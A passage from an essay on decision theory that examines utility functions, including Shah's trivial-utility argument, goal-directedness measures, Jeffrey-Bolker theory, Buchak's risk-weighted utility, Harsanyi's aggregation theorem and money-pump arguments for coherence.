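Broome considered two ways to stop people from making any preferences consistent by redescribing the outcomes. We could treat outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives them no reason for a preference. Both limits are a problem for followers of David Hume, who thought that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. A moderate Humean holds that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent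 with each other. Broome argued that this position can't be sustained, because all practical preferences are consistent unless we impose a limit like these, and any such limit makes some preferences irrational on their own.

James Dreier proposed a more lenient test, which depends on what Maurice cares about. If Maurice doesn't care which alternative he turned down, or never noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he should prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering when he imagines choosing between them, although nobody could offer him that choice.

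Mamou replies that people can pass or fail this test for the wrong reasons. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but only because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home whatever else is on offer, so she fails Dreier's test even though her choices make sense. Dreier could have her consider every such imaginary pair, but then people would have to make a great many impossible comparisons to count as rational. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent and can't show that a description is legitimate.

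Dreier's approach is still better than Broome's for the identification claim. Broome's limits would make the outcomes depend on what it is reasonable to care about, which may differ from what Maurice cares about. If Dreier is right, we have to find out which distinctions Maurice draws, and watching him choose isn't enough, because his choices are the same either way.

Finer descriptions can also change the problem being studied. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* points out that if the players' utilities include the value they place on fairness, the sums of money are no longer the payoffs and the players are playing a different game. This is a difficulty for anyone who wanted to explain how fairness affects the outcome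 of the original game.

### A utility function for anything

Suppose an outcome may include everything that happened and everything the agent did. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses such outcomes to construct a utility function for any behaviour whatsoever. An agent's policy fixes what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. Let

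U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets 1 at every step, and an agent with a different policy gets less, so the agent maximises U. This works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, or one that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Shah finds it hard to see any of them as having preferences in the ordinary sense.

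The same defence works for the victim of a money pump. An agent that pays a penny for each trade from apples to bananas to cherries and back to apples has cyclical preferences over fruit. But its preferences over whole histories may have no cycles, with its favourite history being one in which it keeps making these trades and gets poorer.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still true. Shah explains that in a world without chance, the axioms require little beyond transitivity, and an agent satisfies it if we rank the history it chose above those it passed up. With chance, the other axioms matter too, but they are still hard to test. To show that someone violates independence, an observer has to offer them the same outcomes in different lotteries. But if each outcome is a whole history, it includes the offer that led to it, so the same outcome never appears in two offers.

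Shah was responding to the argument that a highly intelligent AI would correct any incoherence humans could notice, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous if their utility functions are even slightly wrong. Shah objects that if every behaviour maximises some utility function, it would follow that every behaviour is dangerous. A function that wrongly gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which someone stubs a toe is slightly wrong, but it won't cause a catastrophe. The danger comes from getting something general wrong, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality, and then building a system that pursues the result as a goal, which involves more than having a utility function.

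This does not rule out other reasons to expect AI systems to have goals, such as that people may want to build systems that have them. Shah also thinks that an agent which stores a utility function and calculates with it would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple to be stored. Richard Ngo wrote in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's definitions but stood by its main point. Grace (2021) restated the argument, using the example of a creature twitching on the ground, in order to answer it. Answers that appeal to pressure on incoherent agents belong with the coherence arguments. Two other kinds of answer are attempts to restrict the utility function directly.

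### Keeping the trivial function out

One proposal is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on what the agent did to bring it about. The robot's twitching then affects utility only through its effects on that state. The fruit trader ends up with the apples it started with and three cents less, so it has made a mistake unless it prefers having less money.

Shah answers that functions of states can't capture everything we are interested in, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system will have one. In the example of the parent with the treat, once the daughter is eating it, the world may be in the same state whether or not the parent tossed a coin. If only states count, the parent breaks independence again. We could add people's memories of the toss to the state, but if states may contain traces of everything the agent has done, we can rebuild the trivial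 function by giving 1 to the states whose traces match the agent's policy. Restricting utility to states therefore helps only if the states are coarse, and someone has to choose which details to drop.

Another proposal is that we should credit an agent with a goal only if doing so shortens the description of its behaviour. Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions, so that each move takes two bits to record and a list of 20 arbitrary moves takes 40 bits. The trivial utility function for those moves saves nothing, because it has to contain the list. "Get to the charger" may be much shorter, and it also predicts what the robot will do if it starts in another corner.

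Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg turned a version of this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare describing a system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which optimises some function. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour and the prior probabilities.

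A later measure, which Matt MacDermott and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly, than by treating all its options as equally likely. For example, suppose a charger is equally likely to be down the left or the right of two corridors, and a robot that can see it heads for it nine times out of ten. The best prediction based on that goal gives 0.9 to the correct corridor instead of 0.5, so the robot scores

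0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per choice.

A robot that always turns left scores zero if the only goals we consider are about reaching the charger, because it finds the charger only half the time. But if we allow "turn left" as a goal, the same robot gets the maximum score of 1 bit.

These measures are a reasonable answer to the problem of the trivial utility function, since they use evidence to determine whether a utility function is informative about a system. But the investigator still has to choose a description. For maximum entropy goal-directedness, the investigator has to list the variables that goals may concern. The length of a description also depends on its language, and a language with a single word for the twitching robot's table of movements would make the robot's utility function very short.

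### Utility without worlds

All these proposals assume that utility is a function of outcomes, whether those are dinners, states or histories. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that an agent can be rational without such outcomes. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, which has three tenets. First, an agent's beliefs are about which physical configuration the universe is in, each configuration being a possible world. Second, its preferences are given by a function from these worlds to real numbers. Third, the function is computable, meaning that a computer could work out a world's utility to any desired accuracy.

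The view allows agents to care about things they will never observe, and it seems natural that an agent should be able to calculate the function it uses. But if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must contain a method of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

Computability also excludes some preferences that are easy to state. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A computer calculating the utility of the string 0000… to within 1 must stop after reading finitely many zeros and output a number close to −10. It would give the same output for a string that starts with those zeros but has a 1 later, even though that string's utility is 10. So no computable function on worlds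 matches these preferences.

One could drop the third tenet and keep the other two. In a later comment, Demski conceded that the post combined three separate points and "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". The more general proposal is to start from what the agent can think about. Demski uses the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which probabilities and utilities (Jeffrey called them desirabilities) attach to propositions. If A and B can't both be true, then

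U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For Ruth's walk across town, with a 0.7 chance of Thai food and toast otherwise, the formula still gives a utility of 0.7. We can divide "Ruth eats Thai food" in the same way. Suppose she thinks one Thai dinner in a hundred will give her food poisoning, which has a utility of −4. For Thai food to have a utility of 1 overall, a Thai dinner without food poisoning must have a utility of about 1.05. If a hygiene report convinces her that the chance of food poisoning is one in ten, the utility of Thai food drops to 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × (−4), or about 0.55, and she now prefers pizza. Her utility for "Thai food" has changed because her beliefs have changed, but she still cares about the same things.

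Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, argues that even the value of a refreshing swim with friends, one of Savage's examples of an outcome, depends on beliefs about what could follow, since the swimmer might get cramp and drown. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might be outcomes whose value doesn't depend on beliefs. Bolker's axioms rule out such outcomes because they assume that every proposition divides into more specific ones without end.

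The axioms also replace independence with an averaging axiom, which requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when the two can't both be true. Broome calls this much weaker, since propositions keep their actual probabilities and nobody has to imagine a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. The example of the parent with the treat fits easily, because "The parent tosses a coin" divides into a toss the daughter wins and one the son wins, each with a probability of one half, and we never need a fair toss with a certain winner. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) see an advantage in not requiring an agent to consider events it thinks impossible. They also want an agent to be able to have beliefs about itself, and they think this theory handles such beliefs better than Savage's does.

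One drawback of the theory is that the same preferences can fit different pairs of probability and utility functions, and these pairs can differ in more than the zero point and unit of utility. The theory also doesn't solve the problem of Maurice, because he can state his two ways of staying at home as two propositions.

It does, however, let us handle the button without evaluating whole worlds. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1/4 chance that it will never press the button, and divides the other 3/4 between the coming days, with half of it on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5. After one day without a press, the chance that it will ever press falls to 3/5 and its expected utility to 2. After two days the figures are 3/7 and about −1.4. Each update takes simple arithmetic. (Demski notes that an agent like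 this would press the button immediately, since that is certain to give it 10.)

In a review posted under Demski's article, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy questions how often the expectations will be computable when the utility function isn't, and gives a case where they aren't. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent will press the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the chance of a press on any given day. But the chance that the agent ever presses the button is the chance that a random program eventually halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no computer can calculate.

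Kosoy also doubts that we need such preferences, and points out that an agent with them may have no best policy. If the reward for pressing the button grew slightly with each day of delay, waiting one more day would always be better, but never pressing it would be worst of all. Demski replied that an agent could aim to limit its losses instead of finding the perfect policy, and that a theory shouldn't rule out preferences humans might have. That is a fair reason to want a general theory, but the button example doesn't show that people have such preferences.

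### When the agent's concepts change

Kosoy and Demski agree that reductive utility has a serious problem with changing concepts. An agent's values may use concepts that are missing from the physics it later comes to believe. Suppose an agent wants diamonds and believes that carbon atoms are indivisible and all alike. Its utility function counts these atoms in a certain arrangement. The agent then learns that atoms have nuclei and that some carbon nuclei contain an extra neutron. The old function was defined on worlds that the agent now thinks impossible. The agent needs a function on the new worlds, and nothing in the old one determines whether diamonds made of the heavier carbon count.

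In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the agent can keep the proposition "there is a diamond here" and its utility, say 1. Suppose it thinks 1 per cent of diamonds are heavy. By the averaging formula, the utilities of ordinary and heavy diamonds, weighted by 0.99 and 0.01, must average 1. Both utilities could be 1, but ordinary diamonds could also have a utility of 1.01 and heavy ones 0.01, since 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The agent's earlier preferences therefore don't determine whether it cares about heavy diamonds as much as ordinary ones or hardly at all.

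This supports Kosoy's complaint that the theory offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how their desirability changes as the agent learns. Demski hopes to get this from logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics. It lets an agent revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them. Kosoy thinks Demski hasn't shown that this approach works.

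Kosoy would keep the utility function but define it in the agent's own large-scale terms. If someone cares about people, their utility function includes a model of what a person is, and physics is added later as a more detailed theory of how people and other things behave. Kosoy has developed a formal version, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which has its own caveats.

Demski doubts that human values fit any single set of concepts. People might value beautiful things that nobody ever sees, and it isn't clear what kind of object such a value is about. They also move between ways of thinking as different as classical economics, where only individuals have utility, and a hippie's talk of good and bad energy. Combining the values in these two outlooks would take philosophical work that might never be finished. Kosoy replied that unseen beauty is too ill-defined to be a test case, and that humans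 are only partly coherent. Kosoy thinks we should model people as having preferences that change over time, and learn how they change by studying people, since no mathematical principle of rationality determines it.

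## Whether the numbers measure how much an agent cares

Ruth's utility of 0.7 for pizza could reflect a strong liking for pizza or a dislike of leaving her dinner to chance. If it partly reflects that dislike, it overstates how much she cares about pizza.

### Four things called utility

Writers have used "utility" to mean at least four things: the number in the representation theorem, felt pleasure, a person's wellbeing, and strength of preference, which is how much more someone values one outcome than another, apart from their attitude to risk.

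Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism, were drawn to the views that only pleasure and pain matter morally and that only pleasure and pain ultimately motivate people. Schwarz explains in the textbook chapter *Utility* that they therefore didn't properly separate what is good for people from what motivates them, and that many writers still confuse the two.

Economists were more suspicious of strength of preference. In 1936 Franz Alt and others showed how to build a scale with meaningful gaps from direct judgements, such as that someone's preference for $10 over nothing is stronger than their preference for $110 over $100. Most economists considered such judgements meaningless because they rest on introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities also have meaningful gaps, but *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui,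 Barrios and Wakker, 2007) reports that economists came to agree that these utilities were for choices under risk and shouldn't be equated with the older idea of goodness. John Harsanyi disagreed and used these utilities to measure welfare. In the 1990s Daniel Kahneman argued that economists should also study "experienced utility", meaning how outcomes feel.

Amartya Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) gives the best-known argument against equating what people prefer with what is good for them. Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Suppose Ruth gives up a Thai dinner to sit with her ill sister. If the thought of her sister being alone would have spoiled the dinner, Ruth acts from sympathy, and staying may well be better for her. If she would have enjoyed the dinner but thinks she ought to stay, she acts from commitment and chooses what she believes is worse for her than going. Her utility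 function ranks staying above going in both cases.

Perhaps staying was better for Ruth, since she would have felt guilty at the restaurant. But if people always prefer what is better for them, then every sacrifice must be better for the person who makes it, including that of Schwarz's soldier, who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. How strongly someone prefers an outcome can also differ from how much pleasure it would give her. She may care more about whether her grandchildren flourish after she dies than about anything she will live to enjoy.

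### Two agents who look the same

Even if we set pleasure and wellbeing aside, choices between gambles can mislead us about strength of preference. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who prefer $50 for certain to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and doesn't have much else to buy. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory explains both choices by supposing that the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

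Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r for the agent's attitude to risk. If a gamble gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for only a quarter of the gain. Such an agent still believes a fair coin lands heads half the time. Buchak says r reflects how willing the agent is to give up a good worst case for the chance of something better, and is neither a belief nor a desire.

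For gambles with more outcomes, we start from the worst and go up one step at a time, weighting each step by r of the chance of getting at least that far. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. If the agent values money linearly and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth

1 + (1/2)² × (2 − 1) + (1/4)² × (4 − 2) = $1.375,

although it pays $2 on average. The formula is the same as one that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982 to describe how people choose, but Buchak uses it for how they may rationally choose. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that the limits of 0 and 1 for r are only a convention, since any other finite range can give the same preferences. The risk weights therefore have no natural zero or unit, just like utilities.

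Agent 1 maximises the expected value of √x, where x is an amount of money. Agent 2 values money linearly and has r(p) = p². Suppose each is offered a prize X with probability p and nothing otherwise. Agent 1's expected utility is p√X, which is the utility of getting p²X for certain. Agent 2 values the gamble at 0 + p² × (X − 0), which is also p²X. The two agents therefore agree about every gamble of this kind.

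| Gamble | Worth to Agent 1 | Worth to Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 25 | 25 |
| 50% chance of 400, otherwise nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 10% chance of 400, otherwise nothing | 4 | 4 |
| 50% chance of 100, 50% chance of 400 | 225 | 175 |

The two agents value the last gamble differently. Its expected utility for Agent 1 is (10 + 20)/2 = 15, so Agent 1 values it as much as a sure 15² = 225. Agent 2 values it at 100 + (1/2)² × 300 = 175. All along, Agent 1 valued going from nothing to 100 exactly as much as going from 100 to 400, but Agent 2 valued the second gain three times as much as the first. Someone who offered Agent 2 only gambles with a single prize and assumed expected utility theory would wrongly conclude that it valued the two gains equally.

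Many other agents would agree with these two about single prizes. If u(x) = xᵃ and r(p) = p²ᵃ, the gamble is worth p²X for any positive a. Agent 1 has a = 1/2 and Agent 2 has a = 1. An agent with a = 3/4 would value the last gamble at about 194. We can find a from that one answer only because we have assumed these formulas for u and r.

Peel and Zhang (2012), in *On the potential for observational equivalence in experiments on risky choice*, show that if a researcher wrongly assumes that utility is a power of the amount of money, such as √x, people's choices can make them seem to distort probabilities when they don't.

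A defender of expected utility theory can also accept all of Agent 2's choices and redescribe the outcomes, as in the example of the parent with the treat. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) explains how to rewrite Buchak's formula so that ordinary probabilities multiply adjusted utilities. In the last gamble, 100 has a risk weight of 3/4 and 400 has a risk weight of 1/4, so we can write the value as

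1/2 × 150 + 1/2 × 200 = 175.

On this version, "400 as the better result of a coin toss" has a utility of 200, while 400 for certain has a utility of 400. Security is now one of the things Agent 2 wants, whereas for Buchak it is part of how Agent 2 pursues money. Agent 2 makes the same choices on both accounts. The new utilities are odd, though, because 100 as the worse result of a toss has a utility of 150, which is higher than the utility of 100 for certain.

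### Why a curve is not enough

Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the diminishing value of money can't plausibly explain why people are cautious about modest sums. Suppose someone would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich they were. Under expected utility theory, the next $110 must always be worth less to them than the last $100. If extra money never becomes more valuable as they get richer, an extra dollar must lose at least one eleventh of its value every time their wealth grows by $210. After they have gained $21,000, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. As Buchak reports, this person would refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount, however large, and nobody has such preferences.

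Agent 2 avoids this result. It values the small bet at −100 + 1/4 × 210 = −$47.50, so it refuses. But it will risk $1,000 on a coin toss if it could gain more than $3,000. Agent 1 can't do both, and with savings of $10,000 it accepts the small bet.

This calculation treats the bet as the only risk Agent 2 faces. If Agent 2's wealth already depends on many much larger risks, adding the small bet barely changes the spread of outcomes. The bet can then be worth nearly as much as a certain gain of $5, its average, and Agent 2 should accept it. Buchak's theory therefore explains caution over small bets only if people consider the bets more or less in isolation.

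Maurice Allais found choices that no utility function for money can explain under expected utility theory. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. An agent with Agent 1's utilities and Agent 2's risk weights has both preferences. With money in millions, it values the first two options at about 0.022 and 0.012, and the second two at 1 and about 0.992. So people may well both value extra money less the more they have and dislike risk, and we have to separate the two to find out how much they care about a sum of money.

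### Measuring the gaps

One way to do so is to look at which trade-offs people accept. In an example of Buchak's, an agent is indifferent between these two bets on a coin toss:

- $10 on heads and $150 on tails
- nothing on heads and $170 on tails

Suppose an agent is indifferent between two bets on a coin flip. The first pays nothing on heads, and the second pays $10 on heads but $20 less than the first on tails. The extra $10 on heads then makes up for the $20 less on tails. Suppose the agent is still indifferent when $100 is added to the heads prize in both bets. Going from $100 to $110 then makes up for the same loss as going from nothing to $10, which suggests that the two gains are worth the same to the agent.

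On Buchak's view, this inference is sound because heads is the worse result in all four bets. If the tails prizes were $50 and $70 instead of $150 and $170, going from nothing to $10 on heads would still improve the worse result, but going from $100 to $110 would improve the better one. A cautious agent might accept the first trade-off and reject the second, even though both gains are worth the same to it. Someone who values money linearly and gives the better result of a coin toss a weight of one third has exactly these preferences, which expected utility theory rules out.

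Abdellaoui and colleagues used trade-offs of this kind to test whether utilities from gambles match direct judgements of strength of preference. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually and dropped three who gave erratic answers. Each student compared a one-third chance of 5,000 French francs (about $850), with 2,000 otherwise, to a one-third chance of a larger amount, with only 1,000 otherwise. The researchers adjusted the larger amount until the student was indifferent, then used it in place of the 5,000 francs in the next question, and so on for six steps. Each step up compensates for the same loss, getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000, so all six should be equal in utility, whatever weight the student gives to a one-third chance.

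The direct questions involved no gambles. Each student had to find an amount that they preferred to their own first-step amount as strongly as they preferred the first-step amount to 5,000 francs. They then continued upwards in steps that felt equally large. The averages, in francs, were as follows.

| Step | From gambles | From direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (carried over) |
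| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With both methods the steps in francs got larger, so extra money was worth less to the students as the amounts rose.

The researchers also asked 34 of the students what guaranteed amount was as good as a two-thirds chance of their top amount and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. Under expected utility theory, this amount should have a utility of 2/3 and so match the fourth step, 18,023 francs, but the average answer was only 13,329. Earlier research had found that people typically treat a two-thirds chance as if it were about a 51% chance. With that correction, the answer should be just above the third step, at 14,244, and the remaining difference wasn't significant. Similar questions about a one-third chance needed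 no correction, because people tend to give that chance about the right weight.

The students' direct judgements therefore matched a utility function combined with probability weights. If we apply expected utility theory to the questions about a two-thirds chance, as the representation theorem requires, the resulting curve shows the students' interest in extra money fading too quickly. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people evaluated different lengths of time with migraine. There too, the two kinds of measurement agreed after allowing for probability weighting.

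This is the best evidence here that we can measure strength of preference in more than one way, but it is limited. The sums were hypothetical, and the researchers assumed the same probability weights for everyone. The agreement is between group averages, and analyses of individual students showed nothing significant. The direct questions always came after the first set of gambles and started from each student's own first answer, which may have made the results more similar. The direct amounts were also higher at every later step, by about 12 per cent at the last one, and a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 47 people whose answers varied widely.

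Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people answer the trade-off questions by judging how strongly they prefer one amount to another. If so, the agreement isn't surprising, but it supports realism about utility, since strength of preference would help produce the choices.

Response times are another source of evidence. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference* that a single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, but that people often choose faster when it is stronger. This could help with Ruth's dinners, where nobody is offering a gamble. Response times are harder to interpret when the choice involves a gamble. If Bob quickly turns down a coin toss for $100, he may strongly prefer the safe option because he dislikes the risk, so we can't infer from his speed how much he values the second $50.

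### Adding up utilities

Harsanyi's use of utility to measure welfare was part of a defence of utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that one state of affairs is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects on each person but never justified adding, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 seems to supply the justification. Suppose that:

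- for each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall also satisfies the axioms;
- a lottery that is at least as good for everyone as another is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

Then we can choose a utility function for each person so that the overall ranking follows the sum of their expected utilities. Harsanyi wrote about people's preferences, whereas Greaves writes about what is good for them. Broome adds that if people assign their own probabilities, an overall ranking can meet all three conditions only if they all assign the same ones.

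Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that a sum of utilities need not be a sum of wellbeing. Suppose Ann and Ben could each have a bad, a middling or a good life, and that for each of them a coin toss between the bad and the good life is exactly as good as the middling one. Each person's utilities for the three lives can then be 0, 10 and 20, but the amounts of wellbeing might be 0, 100 and 400. By Harsanyi's sum, two middling lives (10 + 10) are as good as one good life and one bad life (20 + 0). But the two middling lives contain 200 units of wellbeing in total and the other pair contains 400, so a utilitarian should prefer the other pair. If these are the right amounts, Harsanyi has argued for adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing, which favours the worse off and isn't utilitarianism.

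Harsanyi never really answered this. He thought Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while refusing to call the utilities welfare, and called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". In an imaginary dialogue from 1976, Sen had already explained that his welfare numbers reflected his own views of people's welfare and the gaps between them.

The missing premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis in *Weighing Goods*, is that one option is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives her at least as great an expected amount of good. If this is true, Ann's wellbeing can't be 0, 100 and 400, because the coin toss would be worth 200 and would be better for her than the middling life. Broome defends the hypothesis by arguing that we have a clear idea of one thing being *better* than another, but no clear idea of *how much* better until we weigh goods against each other.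 Choosing between lotteries involves such weighing, since a gain if the coin lands heads has to make up for a loss if it lands tails, so it is reasonable to use these choices to set the scale.

Greaves goes further and argues that the dispute is about what "wellbeing" means. If someone asks whether a cubic package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide, the answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. According to Greaves, "wellbeing" was probably indeterminate in the same way before decision theory. People agreed well enough about which lives were better, but their use of the word didn't determine a single scale for measuring how much better. Harsanyi was entitled to choose a scale and then show that utilitarianism is true on that scale, just as a physicist may decide that "mass" will mean rest mass.

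Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale. If wellbeing is pleasure, we might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or use whatever quantity in the brain happiness depends on. But many distinguishable levels could separate two states that differ very little in importance. Utilities at least come from judgements about which risks are worth taking to get from one life to another, so they have some connection with how much the difference matters. Greaves accepts that the theorem doesn't establish how to compare Ann's units with Ben's, so it supports at most a weighted sum of their wellbeing.

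This is a good reply to the demand that Harsanyi prove his utilities are the real amounts of wellbeing, but it is less convincing as a claim that there was no real question about whether they are. The French students could say when two preferences felt equally strong without considering gambles, and people may be able to make similar judgements about their lives. If those judgements matched the utilities, Harsanyi's choice of scale would be supported by evidence as well as being convenient.

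Risk weighting instead threatens Harsanyi's premises. With r(p) = p² and wellbeing of 0, 100 and 400, the coin toss would be worth 1/4 × 400 = 100, as good for Ann as the middling life. But if Ann's ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms for all lotteries, her trade-offs will show that r(p) = p and recover the utilities 0, 10 and 20. If it doesn't, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to her.

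Sen's distinction also limits how far Greaves's defence applies to an agent's own utility function. If Ruth's preferences include a commitment to her sister, adding the two sisters' utilities counts her sister's wellbeing twice. Greaves avoids this by starting from what is good for each person. But the function that measures Ruth's wellbeing then ranks the evening at the restaurant above the evening with her sister, even though Ruth chooses to stay with her sister.

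## Whether rationality requires having a utility function

The theorem gives Ruth a utility function only if her preferences satisfy the axioms, and many people's preferences don't. The usual reason for thinking that they should is that an agent who breaks the axioms can end up worse off by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the version of this coherence argument that people use about AI:

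1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Philosophers more often argue that a rational agent *ought* to satisfy the axioms, because it ought not to defeat its own ends. Both arguments depend on the first premise, and the evidence for it comes from money pumps.

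### Pumping money out of a cycle

Suppose Ruth prefers Thai food to pizza, pizza to curry, and curry to Thai food, and will pay a dollar to swap a meal voucher for one she prefers. She starts with a Thai voucher. She pays a dollar to swap it for a curry voucher, another to swap that for a pizza voucher, and a third to swap that for a Thai voucher. She now has the voucher she started with and three dollars less.

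Suppose Ruth cares only about dinner and money, unlike the fruit trader, who might enjoy trading in circles. She can still avoid being exploited by this dealer if she looks ahead, provided a refusal ends the trading. She can see that if she accepts the pizza, she will then accept the Thai food and end up three dollars down. She prefers curry to that outcome, so she makes only the first swap and pays a dollar for the curry she wanted.

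A cleverer dealer can get a dollar from her even if she knows every offer in advance. First, she can pay a dollar to keep her Thai voucher and end the dealing. If she declines, she can swap the voucher for pizza and stop. If she declines that too, she can swap it for curry or keep it. She knows she would take the curry at the last offer, so at the second offer she is choosing between pizza and curry, and she would take the pizza. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between pizza and Thai food minus a dollar, and she pays the dollar. She could have kept the voucher without paying by refusing all three offers.

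Ruth could resolve at the start to refuse every offer, but at the last one she would have to turn down curry for Thai food even though she prefers curry. The money pump argument therefore depends on the assumption that a rational agent chooses what it prefers at each point. This assumption is modest, and cyclic preferences do look like a defect.

### Options the agent does not rank

Completeness is harder to defend. In Thornley's example, an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, as it would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either option would make it prefer that option. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't create a preference, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. The agent can still pick one if it has to, but an arbitrary pick doesn't show that it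 values them equally.

We can try to money-pump this agent too. It starts with the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent may accept because it doesn't rank these options. The dealer then offers the egg for the album. If the agent accepts again, it has the egg but has lost the dollar.

Unlike Ruth, this agent has no preference that leads it to make either trade. Its loss is certain only if we also assume something about how it chooses between options it doesn't rank, and whether it considers what it gave up. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, which blocks the pump. An agent following this policy will keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar.

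This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the policy did require this. After turning down X, the agent would have to reject Y because Y is worse than X, and take Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Everything available after turning down X was therefore worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

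An agent can have a policy of keeping the album without preferring it to the egg, because the policy applies only after the agent has given up the egg and the dollar. If the agent had inherited the album and someone offered it the egg, it could choose either. The agent does need a memory, since it can lose the dollar if it forgets its earlier trades. A defender of completeness could say that it is irrational to let an option that is no longer available affect a choice, but that would be a new premise, and the money pump doesn't support it.

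The policy also makes the agent easy to misread. When the agent swaps the egg and the dollar for the album and keeps the album, it seems to assign the album more utility, but it might keep the egg next week.

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, adds that completeness is too much to require of a finite mind. The representation theorems require a ranking of infinitely many prospects, and people can't form infinitely many preferences, so rationality can hardly require them to. A weaker requirement is that an agent's preferences could be extended to a complete ranking without contradiction. An agent who meets it may have a set of utility functions. One function might assign 10 to the egg, 5 to the album and 1 to each dollar, while another assigns 20 to the album and the same values to the rest. Both rank the egg and a dollar above the egg alone, so the agent prefers the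 egg and a dollar. They rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, so the agent has no preference between those two.

### Are there coherence theorems?

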